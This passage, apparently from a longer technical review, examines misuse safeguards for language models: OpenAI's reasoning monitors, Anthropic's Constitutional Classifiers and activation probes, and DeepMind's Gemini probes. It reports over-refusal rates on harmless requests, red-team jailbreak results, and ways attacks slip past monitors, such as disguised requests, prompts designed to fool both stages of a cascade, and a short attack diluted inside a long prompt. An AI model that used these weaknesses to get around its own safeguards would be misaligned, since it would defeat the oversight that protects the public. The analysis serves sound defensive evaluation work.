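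OpenAI uses it most heavily when it launches a new model. It often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns what people do with the model. Changing a policy takes less time than retraining a classifier. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total compute in some launches. At that level, it adds about 19% to the compute used for everything else, which is a lot for a safeguard but much less than the doubling that Kramár and colleagues estimated for a moderator as capable as the main model.

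Reasoning about every message would be slow and expensive, so in some fields small classifiers decide what the Safety Reasoner examines. The Safety Reasoner sometimes runs alongside the main model without delaying the answer, and OpenAI intervenes afterwards if it finds something unsafe. For images and the video generator Sora 2, it checks outputs step by step and can block them in real time.

### The two-tier biology monitor

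OpenAI put a reasoning monitor on its o3 and o4-mini models, according to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. OpenAI then described a two-tier version in July 2025, in the system card (the safety document published with a model) for ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can browse the web and use software. ChatGPT agent was the first release that OpenAI treated as having High capability in biology, its term for a model that might help a novice create a known biological threat.

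A fast classifier first checks whether a text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model compares it with a list of three kinds of content. *Biological weaponization* covers help with no likely legitimate use. *High-risk dual use* covers detailed help that could serve either a vaccine laboratory or an attacker. *Low-risk dual use* covers general explanations that wouldn't let anyone carry out an experiment. The monitor checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer, and it can block an answer before the user sees it.

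OpenAI reported these results for the two tiers:

| Tier | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Separate biology from everything else | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Separate dangerous help from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two recall figures suggests that the system catches about 80% of dangerous content. That estimate is probably too low for ordinary use, because OpenAI tested only the topic classifier on text resembling its normal traffic. It tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version.

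A false alarm from the reasoning monitor does more harm than one from the topic classifier. About a quarter of what the topic classifier passes on isn't biology, which wastes some computing. When the reasoning monitor raises a false alarm, a biologist loses a legitimate answer. About 35% of its flags on the hard test set were false alarms. The share in real traffic could be lower, because most biology questions are easier to judge, or higher, because truly dangerous ones are much rarer. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to get high recall.

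### What red-teamers got through in 2025

Sixteen red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety attacked ChatGPT agent before its release. They made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for dangerous material. OpenAI says it either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed. The red-teamers also reported 25 cases in which the agent seemed too cautious about harmless biology.

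OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the policy text and the monitor's chains of thought, which ordinary attackers don't have. Over four rounds of testing that began with o3, the institute found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three attacks that beat some layers of its defences but not all. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

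When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reused the monitor without testing it again, but outsiders tested the new model with its safeguards. OpenAI describes several campaigns:

- Nineteen biologists reported 46 possible jailbreaks after about 380 hours of work. Three contained specific information that OpenAI thought would be useful for making a weapon, and OpenAI says the monitor would have blocked all three.
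- Participants on a platform run by the company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 good jailbreak reports. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that the monitor would have blocked 58. The other two, it decided, weren't harmful.
- FAR.AI found one possible attack on the whole system in 80 hours, but the answers it produced were much worse.
- The UK AI Security Institute found several jailbreaks that beat the model's own refusals, and one that beat every layer. OpenAI was still patching that one when it published the card.

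The first two results are weaker evidence than the last, although they look excellent for the monitor. The phrase "would have blocked" suggests that OpenAI ran the monitor on conversations written mainly to fool the main model. Someone who knows that a second model will judge the answer can design the conversation to fool both, as the institute did. The institute had help that real attackers lack, so its success shows that such attacks exist, but not how long an outsider would need to find one.

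OpenAI also argues that making a weapon takes weeks or months of repeated questions, during which an attacker's account would collect many flags. Automated systems and human experts review flagged accounts. They can ban the owners, and they look for banned people who return under new accounts. In extreme cases, OpenAI may notify the police. In a trial, OpenAI ran two days of red-teaming traffic through this process, and staff reviewed and banned every active red-teamer's account.

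Enforcement is harder when a company builds its own product on OpenAI's models, because hundreds of people may share one account. With GPT-5, OpenAI added a field called a safety identifier, which lets such companies mark each request with a code for the person who sent it. OpenAI can then ban only that person, and can hold back answers to flagged users until the monitor has finished checking them. Companies that repeatedly send harmful biology requests and decline to use the field may lose access.

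### What has changed since

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), first published on 3 September, describes the same two tiers and calls the second a safety reasoner "similar to gpt-oss-safeguard". The monitor now covers chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology.

The first tier has changed more. Besides an updated topic classifier, OpenAI uses classifiers trained on the main model's activations, and a flag from any of them sends the text to the reasoner. In higher-risk uses, these classifiers can also pause an answer while the model is producing it. A separate check then decides whether the answer is harmful, and the answer either resumes or stops for good. OpenAI first deployed this system with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra earlier in 2026. According to OpenAI's card for those models, automated systems also look across conversations for unsafe patterns that would not be visible at any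 single moment.

OpenAI now also acts against accounts more gradually. Before banning a user, it may add monitoring, switch the account to stricter blocking, or invite the user to apply for a programme for vetted researchers.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sorted requests into those a model should refuse and those it should answer, then tested Astra with its safeguards on both groups. Astra refused 82.9% of the first group, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also failed to answer 4.7% of the harmless requests, compared with about 1% for Sol. These figures cover the model and its safeguards together, so they don't measure how much the monitor contributed to either change. OpenAI reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met its criteria, although its own searches found new cybersecurity jailbreaks that it then had to address.

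### Policies that a moderator has not seen

The OpenAI tests mostly used OpenAI's own policies or ones adapted from them, which is a poor guide to how well a moderator will follow a stranger's. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, published in June, tested this with 1,000 conversations in ten fields, including privacy, fraud and academic integrity. Each conversation came with three policies of increasing difficulty:

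- **L0** has about 16 separate rules. Some concern what happens in the conversation, and others only share its topic.
- **L1** adds exceptions that cancel a rule and conditions that make one stricter, for about 29 rules in all.
- **L2** has about 33 rules of the same kinds, rewritten in the terms of a fictional system that the policy defines. A model can't rely on what it already believes to be harmful.

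The moderator had to name every violated rule, usually five to seven, and no others. Zhang and colleagues gave ten general models and the two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard the whole policy at once. In a second test, they asked about one rule at a time and supplied the other rules that affected it. This let them include three more moderators that accept custom rules but can't return a list. The table shows how often the complete answer was right.

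| Model | Rules presented | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Together | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Together | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Together | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Together | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | One at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
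| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | One at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |
| FlexGuard | One at a time | 26.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| DynaGuard | One at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The fifth custom moderator, ShieldLM, got almost nothing right.

With the whole L1 policy in its prompt, gpt-oss-safeguard nearly always made at least one mistake. The policy's length probably explains part of this, since the rules added at L1 alone come to about 1,200 tokens, at least twice the length that OpenAI recommends for an entire policy. When the rules came one at a time, the larger version's score rose from 2.0% to 42.3%, so it could apply most of the rules individually but not all of them at once. A developer can get this improvement by splitting up a policy, but that takes about 29 calls per conversation and the work of deciding which rules belong together.

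These scores understate how well the moderators would do in many real uses. Zhang and colleagues also report how far the predicted lists differ from the correct ones, which lets us estimate the number of mistakes. With L1 rules presented one at a time, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard made about one mistake per conversation, so it judged roughly 97% of the rules correctly. Even on a whole L2 policy, GPT-5.5 got only two or three of the 33 rules wrong. That accuracy would often be good enough for deciding whether to send a conversation to a human, but not for telling a user which rule they broke.

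The reference labels may also contain errors. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and a majority vote of three models set the labels. Human experts checked a random sample and agreed more than 90% of the time. If 1% of the labels were wrong, a perfect moderator would match all 33 in about 72% of cases.

On separate rules, models often reacted to a keyword without checking who said it or whether the speaker was rejecting the idea. On L1, they applied exceptions too readily. A moderator on the spoiler forum would make the same mistake by allowing a post that had the word "spoiler" in its text but not in its title. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to its highest setting helped with the harder policies. On a looser measure that accepts nearly correct lists, it added 5.5 points at L1 and 14.5 at L2, but changed little at L0.

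General models had the practical drawback of declining to judge some cases. GPT-5.5 declined 7.9% of them, presumably because the conversations were about harmful subjects, and the scores exclude those cases. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model declined only 0.5%.

### When to train a classifier instead

OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering one for more complex risks. The size of the advantage is unknown, because OpenAI gives no figure and neither its tables nor *SafePyramid* includes a classifier trained for the policy being tested.

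A trained classifier is better for checking every message on a large service because it is faster and cheaper. It also gives a score, so the developer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. With a moderator that returns only 0 or 1, she has to reword the policy and test again. A small classifier that was never trained to follow instructions also can't follow those hidden in a post, though other tricks may work on it.

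A moderator that reads a written policy is the better choice when there are no labelled examples yet to train a classifier on. OpenAI recommends it for new or changing harms and for subjects too subtle for a small classifier, when a clear label matters more than a quick one. The SafePro test gives this some support, since gpt-oss-safeguard recognised far more of the unsafe instructions than Qwen3Guard did. But it still missed about half of them, so the ability to read a policy doesn't fully make up for what a moderator hasn't learned.

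The choice can also change over time. A developer facing a new kind of fraud could start with a written policy, revise it as cases come in and have people check a sample of the labels. Once the policy stops changing and she has several thousand reliable examples, she can train a classifier for most of the traffic and keep the slower moderator for doubtful cases. The spoiler forum may never reach that point, because it gets only a few hundred posts a day and its members keep arguing about the rule.

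## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A developer who has a written policy but no labelled examples can have a language model write the examples, then train a fast classifier on them. Anthropic uses this method to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It calls the policy a *constitution* and the results Constitutional Classifiers. The first version, from January 2025, increased the compute needed to run the model by almost a quarter. The second, from January 2026, adds about 1%, mainly because a probe on the main model's activations now does the first check.

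### The 2025 system

The constitution lists forbidden kinds of content and permitted kinds that resemble them, such as explanations of high-school chemistry. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, generated requests in every category, followed by harmful and harmless answers, with a model that had not been trained to refuse. They produced more examples by translating and rewording these and by applying known jailbreaking methods. When a new kind of misuse appears, Anthropic can add a rule and generate more examples without waiting for real cases.

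Anthropic trained two classifiers on this data. The input classifier judged the user's prompt. The output classifier estimated, after each token of the main model's answer, how likely the finished answer was to be harmful, and software stopped the answer if the estimate exceeded a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get it to answer ten weapons-related questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. They submitted 113 reports, none of which showed the prototype answering all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is far too high a rate for a product.

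The figures people usually quote for the 2025 system are 23.7% extra compute and a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals. Both come from a version that followed the prototype and that Sharma and colleagues tested only with automated attacks. With these classifiers, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The rise in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. This version covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the same improvements to the prototype's broader constitution, the false positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%.

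Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because, like OpenAI, it expects that someone making a biological weapon would need to ask questions for weeks or months. Its February 2026 Risk Report estimates that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers. The most successful red-teamer in 2025 got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a project had ten steps that each needed a detailed answer, an attacker with a 60% chance at every step would complete it about 0.6% of the time (0.6^10). This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, as does a similar model by Sharma and colleagues. In practice, a method that works on one question often works on the next, and a universal jailbreak would work on nearly all of them.

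### Judging the answer together with its prompt

The 2025 output classifier did not receive the prompt, so it missed some disguised content that looked harmless without the prompt that explained it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found this weakness in further testing, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

Disguises also make the model less competent. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but its score fell to 49% under one jailbreak that used disguise and to 32.3% under another. An attacker would struggle to build anything with wrong answers to a third or more of the questions that the model could otherwise handle. But the difference between the two scores suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that lowers accuracy less.

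Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*. It checks the prompt first, then checks the answer together with the prompt, a few tokens at a time, as the main model writes. This required no special training because the existing input classifier worked well when it was also given the answer. The new design used 50% more compute than the old one because a larger model now had to process the answers.

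Red-teamers tested both designs on eight weapons-related questions. Anthropic counts an attack as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. The red-teamers found 13 such attacks on the old design in 695,000 attempts, and two on the exchange classifier in 226,000. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got all eight answers, and it took 100 hours to find.

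### What a cascade costs

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade from two exchange classifiers. Only the larger one can block an exchange, so the developer can set the smaller one's threshold low. The average cost of checking an exchange is

cost = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ is the cost of the first check, *c*₂ the cost of the second and *f* the share of traffic that goes on to the second. In this cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second check costs 1, the total is

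1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.433

and the first check accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or about 77% of it. Even a free second classifier would save less than a quarter of the total. A cheaper first check can save much more. If it costs almost nothing and passes on 5.5% of traffic, the total falls to 0.055, about an eighth of what it was. Anthropic's final system has a first check like this, and the researchers report the same eightfold saving.

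Compute fell by a factor of 5.4 from the exchange classifier to the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues say that the updated second classifier alone accounts for a factor of 3, which leaves only about 1.8 for the cascade itself. The simple calculation above gives 2.3 (1 / 0.433). The paper doesn't explain the difference, which may come from rounding or from computation that the simple formula leaves out.

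OpenAI's biology monitor is also a cascade, but its topic classifier sends anything about biology to the next stage. Anthropic trained its first classifier to detect harmful exchanges, so most ordinary biology questions should never reach the second.

A cascade also gives attackers a weaker target, because the second classifier never checks a prompt that gets past the first. Anthropic set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its internal collection, but an attacker can look for a method that isn't in the collection.

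### Cheaper monitors from the model's own activations

Anthropic had already looked for a first check that needed almost no extra computation. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared separate classifiers of several sizes with two monitors that reuse the main model's computation. One was a *linear probe*, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The other was a retrained copy of the main model's last layer that received the same input as the original layer.

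They trained the monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them about biological weapons, and tested them on harmful prompts that included 2,500 from the earlier red-teaming. The best probes outperformed a separate classifier that would add 2% to the cost of the main model, but did worse than one that would add 9%. The retrained layer did about as well as a classifier that would add 25%. The researchers estimate that the simplest probes would add 0.1% and the retrained layer 4.25%, but call these figures illustrative because the true ones are confidential.

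The probe's performance depended heavily on how it combined evidence from different tokens. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest separate classifier, because a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average of a long text. (Kramár and colleagues faced a harder version of this problem with very long inputs to Gemini.) A better probe scored every token and kept a running average, giving equal weight to the new score and the previous average. The prompt's score was the highest value this running average reached. If three dangerous tokens in a row each score 1 in a 100-token prompt and the others score 0, the plain average is 0.03, but the running average reaches 0.875.

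In some tests, adding a first check that used little compute made the cascade slightly more accurate than its strongest classifier alone. The researchers think this is because the two made different mistakes. The first check cleared many harmless prompts that the strongest classifier would have flagged, but few of the harmful ones.

None of these monitors had faced an attacker trying to fool them. The red-teamers' prompts came from attacks on other classifiers and a different model. The 2025 study warned that probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is manipulating.

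### Training the probe

The probe in the 2026 system uses activations from every layer. For each token *t*, software joins them into one long vector, ψ*ₜ*, and the probe computes

*zₜ* = *W* · ψ*ₜ* + *b*

Training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*. The classifier outputs a *logit*, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, 3 means about 95% and −3 about 5%.

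One odd token can produce a high logit, and a single flag can cut off an entire answer. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

*z̄ₜ* = (*zₜ* + *zₜ*₋₁ + … + *zₜ*₋₁₅) / 16

In use, the probe keeps a running average like the one in the earlier study, because this requires storing only one number between tokens. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 gave worse results.

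The labels cause another difficulty, because each applies to an entire exchange. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph about the history of chemistry. One continues harmlessly, and the other goes on to give dangerous instructions. The opening gets the label "harmless" in one case and "harmful" in the other. If training counts every token equally, it pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the opening, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers wanted a low score there and a high one only once the dangerous part began, so they weighted the tokens by their scores:

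loss = Σ*ₜ* *wₜ* × ℓ(*y*, *z̄ₜ*)

*wₜ* = exp(*z̄ₜ*/τ) / Σ*ₛ* exp(*z̄ₛ*/τ)

Here *y* is the label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The penalty ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigned to the correct label, so it is large when the probe is confidently wrong. A *softmax* turns the scores into weights *wₜ* that add up to 1, and τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly it favours the highest scores.

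The table works through an invented exchange with only three positions, where the smoothed logits are −3, −1 and 3.

| Smoothed logit | Weight | Penalty if the exchange is harmful | Penalty if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.2% | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| −1 | 1.8% | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 98.0% | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| **Loss with equal weights** | | 1.47 | 1.14 |
| **Loss with softmax weights** | | 0.08 | 2.99 |

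If the exchange is harmful, the researchers want low scores at the start and a high score at the end, as here. Equal weights would still produce a large loss from the low scores, but softmax weights almost eliminate their contribution. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm that would have stopped the answer, and the softmax loss is nearly as large as the loss at that position alone. Low scores throughout a harmful exchange would also produce a large loss. If all three logits were −3, the weights would be equal and the loss would be 3.05.

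Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work they hadn't used in training. Smoothing and softmax weights each lowered the share of attacks that succeeded, and together they lowered it further. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe used activations from all layers, and using fewer layers gave worse results. The probe beat the small classifier from the first stage of the cascade and almost matched the larger one from the second stage.

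It also needs far less computation than either. The researchers estimate that a probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even though the researchers had set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations. The probe would wrongly flag a chemistry student's requests more often than requests for recipes.

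### Combining the probe with a classifier

The final system uses the probe as the first stage, and Cunningham and colleagues tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A request goes through it as follows:

1. While Sonnet processes the prompt and writes its answer, the probe keeps a running score from Sonnet's activations.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues without any further check. About 94.5% of traffic goes no further than this.
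3. If the score passes the threshold, a classifier trained from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 judges the answer together with its prompt.
4. Software combines the two logits and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

The final score is

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Suppose a disguised request gets a logit of 3 from the probe but −1 from the classifier. The final score is 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × (−1) = 1.2, so the exchange still looks harmful. A student's question about an industrial accident might get 2 from the probe and −4 from the classifier. The final score is then 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−4) = −0.7, so the classifier's low score can prevent a needless refusal.

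The Haiku classifier and the probe tend to make different mistakes. The Haiku classifier has to interpret the text with less capacity than the main model. The probe uses the main model's own activations, and if that model has interpreted a disguised request well enough to answer it, those activations probably contain some trace of its meaning. But the probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. A full language model can do more with context, which may be why the separate classifiers flagged fewer harmless scientific requests.

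Cunningham and colleagues checked this by comparing how the monitors ranked the recorded attacks. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked them less similarly than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, although the two classifiers cost more to run.

Simple statistics show why the difference matters. Suppose that two classifiers are equally accurate, that their errors follow a bell curve, and that the errors have correlation ρ. Averaging their scores multiplies the typical size of the error by

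√((1 + ρ) / 2)

If each classifier alone misses 2.3% of harmful items, averaging their scores reduces the miss rate to about 2.0% when the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.9, 1.0% when it is 0.5 and 0.2% when it is 0. A second classifier is therefore hardly worth adding if it mostly makes the same mistakes as the first.

The measured benefit may be a little too high, because the researchers chose the best weights for each pair using the same attacks they tested it on. This probably matters little for the probe and the Haiku classifier, where equal weights did almost as well. A more serious concern is that the two parts may make more of the same errors under attack. The correlation was measured on recorded prompts, but someone attacking the combined system would search for prompts that fool both parts.

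*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its final output. That is plausible, but the red-teamers attacked the probe and the classifier together, so their results can't show how well the probe alone would resist an attack.

### How the four systems compare

The table shows the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared. The "last generation" is their own implementation of the 2025 design, and its cost is set at 100%.

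| System | Guarded model | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

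The large saving in compute is plausible because it follows from how little compute a probe uses and how little traffic goes to the second stage. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The percentage would presumably be higher for a model that uses less compute, such as Sonnet, because the same check would make up a larger share of the total. Anthropic also mentions a hundredfold saving compared with running the Haiku classifier on everything, but this comes from an experiment on recorded data. With 5.5% of live traffic going to the second stage, the saving is about eighteenfold.

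At these rates, the final system would block about 500 exchanges in a million, more than the two-stage cascade's 360. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, but that comparison uses the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. The drop from the previous generation in the table is 32%. Anthropic also calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, which could include some harmful ones.

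Even the ranking by refusals is uncertain. Anthropic measured the final system in December 2025 by running it on live traffic without letting it block anything, and measured the others during their first week in use. People may have been asking for different things in those periods.

The evidence on security is weaker than the evidence on cost, because the red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities. If every attempt had the same small, independent chance of success, the results would give these rates:

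| System | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Final system with probe | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

All four ranges overlap. If the final system were no more secure than the last generation, a result at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time. The evidence that the newer designs as a group are more secure is stronger. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, a result that chance alone would match or beat only about 4% or 5% of the time. Both calculations overstate the evidence because they treat attempts as independent. A red-teamer may send thousands of variations on one idea, and the final system received about 114 attempts per hour of work.

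Cunningham and colleagues also note that the one successful attack on the final system took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum time of the four systems. But a system with 13 successful attacks has more chances of a quick one than a system with a single attack. The average time for the two-stage cascade was 33 hours.

The conditions also changed between tests. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It also paid relatively more for universal attacks and less for attacks that answered only a few questions, which may have discouraged people from submitting partial successes or attracted more skilled attackers. The guarded models differed between tests as well. The researchers doubt that this had much effect on the comparison between the first two systems, because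 earlier work found that resistance depends mainly on the classifiers. In the final system, however, the probe is part of the guarded model, so changing the model also changes the probe.

All eight questions concerned weapons, so the results don't show how well such classifiers would stop fraud or cyberattacks, where harmful requests can be much harder to tell from harmless ones.

### Attackers outside the bounty programme

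No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but outside experts did. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that this took substantial effort and automated tools. The result matters because participants had found none in 569,000 attempts on the cascade, nearly three times as many as on the final system. The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and FAR.AI have also red-teamed various versions of the classifiers, though the paper doesn't report their findings separately.

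Anthropic has since built an automated system that outperformed its bounty hunters at attacking its biological-weapons classifiers. An October 2026 update to the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap compares the system with people who took part in its bounties between April and September, using eight questions and three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier and equalled it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

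Anthropic hasn't said how many of these attacks would count as universal jailbreaks, or whether its system had information that an outsider would lack. An attack might beat a weak human submission and still be harmless. Even so, the comparison makes the earlier bounty results less reassuring, since they measured what people could find, and a well-equipped attacker would automate the search.

Anthropic keeps changing the classifiers in response to such tests, so the version in use today may be stronger or weaker than the one in the January paper. By February 2026, it offered a standing bounty of up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and the program had over 100 active participants a month. It usually ran a separate bounty before major changes. It also pays companies to search criminal forums for jailbreaks on sale. Anthropic has also extended its use of classifiers to cybersecurity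 with Claude Fable 5.

### Traffic that the classifiers don't check

A classifier can fail because of errors in the software around it. In the 2025 red-teaming, an error let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made one report seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues had similar trouble in their own tests and recommend testing the system end to end.

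A much larger gap became public in August 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's admission that, from May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged.

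Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message sent during those months, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them and deliberate red-teaming accounted for another 378, which left 62. That is a small number among 133 million exchanges, though it depends on how well one model can recognise harmful ones. The red-teamers who tested the final system made only 198,000 attempts to get past its classifiers, whereas the contractors during those months faced no classifiers.

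Anthropic turns the classifiers off for some customers, because a vaccine researcher may need the information they block. In February 2026, one life sciences company was allowed up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them. Anthropic vets these users by hand. It also offers models without the classifiers to people with US security clearances on secret government networks. In these cases, safety depends on who gets an account and whether anyone steals it, so Anthropic has outside firms watch for stolen access keys.

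Checking conversations afterwards can catch some of what the live classifiers miss. In February, Anthropic gave this low priority because it hadn't found the results useful enough to act on. Since June, it has used self-assessment, which Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. After each answer, software adds a short instruction, and the same model assesses whether the conversation seems harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. Like a probe, this reuses computation the model has already done. The conversation's intermediate results are still in memory, so the model only has to process the instruction and generate a few tokens.

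On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful and 94% of those it rated as high priority, with a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another model, so they exclude any harm that neither detected. A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for blocking answers, but it is workable for choosing which conversations to examine more closely. Zhang and colleagues say the method has already revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

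## Google DeepMind's activation probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind published a study of probes in January 2026, the same month as Anthropic's second system. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes that Google has put into the public versions of Gemini.

Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard to classify because they can look much like requests for help defending a system, and somewhat like ordinary programming. Gemini also accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and probes that work well on short prompts often fail on very long ones.

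### What a linear probe computes

A linear probe scores each token by a weighted sum of its activations, as in Anthropic's system. The simplest version uses one layer, with an activation vector *xⱼ* for each token *j*, and averages the scores over all *n* tokens:

score = (1/*n*) Σ*ⱼ* *w* · *xⱼ* + *b*

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that attacks tend to get positive scores and harmless prompts negative ones.

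Running a probe takes very little computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that an averaging probe on Llama-3.3-70B, which has 8,192 activations per token in each layer, needs about 8,192 arithmetic operations per token. A more elaborate probe needs twice that. A separate moderator with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, roughly a million times as many as the elaborate probe. The estimates for the probes exclude computing the activations, which the main model does anyway.

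### What probes could do in 2025

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect *high-stakes* conversations, which could lead to significant harm. This category is broader than misuse because it includes honest requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations and labelled the test conversations, which came from six other datasets.

The probes ranked conversations by stakes about as well as separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But with the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, and the best language model 55%. The researchers conclude that neither could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples of the kind of conversation being tested improved the probe noticeably, and with more examples it outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

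A single word could mislead the probe, which flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" but not the same question without "emergency". Humour sometimes lowered the score of a serious request, and so did respectable language, as in a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering". Placing a harmful request after a harmless one about a trip to Barcelona also lowered the score.

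McKenzie and colleagues then combined the probe with a language model in a cascade. The language model judged only the conversations with probe scores closest to the median, and the cascade averaged the two scores. This often matched the performance of the language model alone with a half or a third of the compute. However, half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. In ordinary traffic, where harm is rare, the median conversation is plainly harmless, so the same rule would mostly send the language model conversations that don't need its review.

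### How a long prompt hides a short attack

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens. Ten of them, next to each other, ask for help with an attack and score +6 each, and the other 990 are harmless code and score −1 each. The average is

(10 × 6 − 990 × 1) / 1,000 = −0.93

An averaging probe with a threshold of 0 therefore passes the prompt, although the average over the ten tokens that matter is +6.

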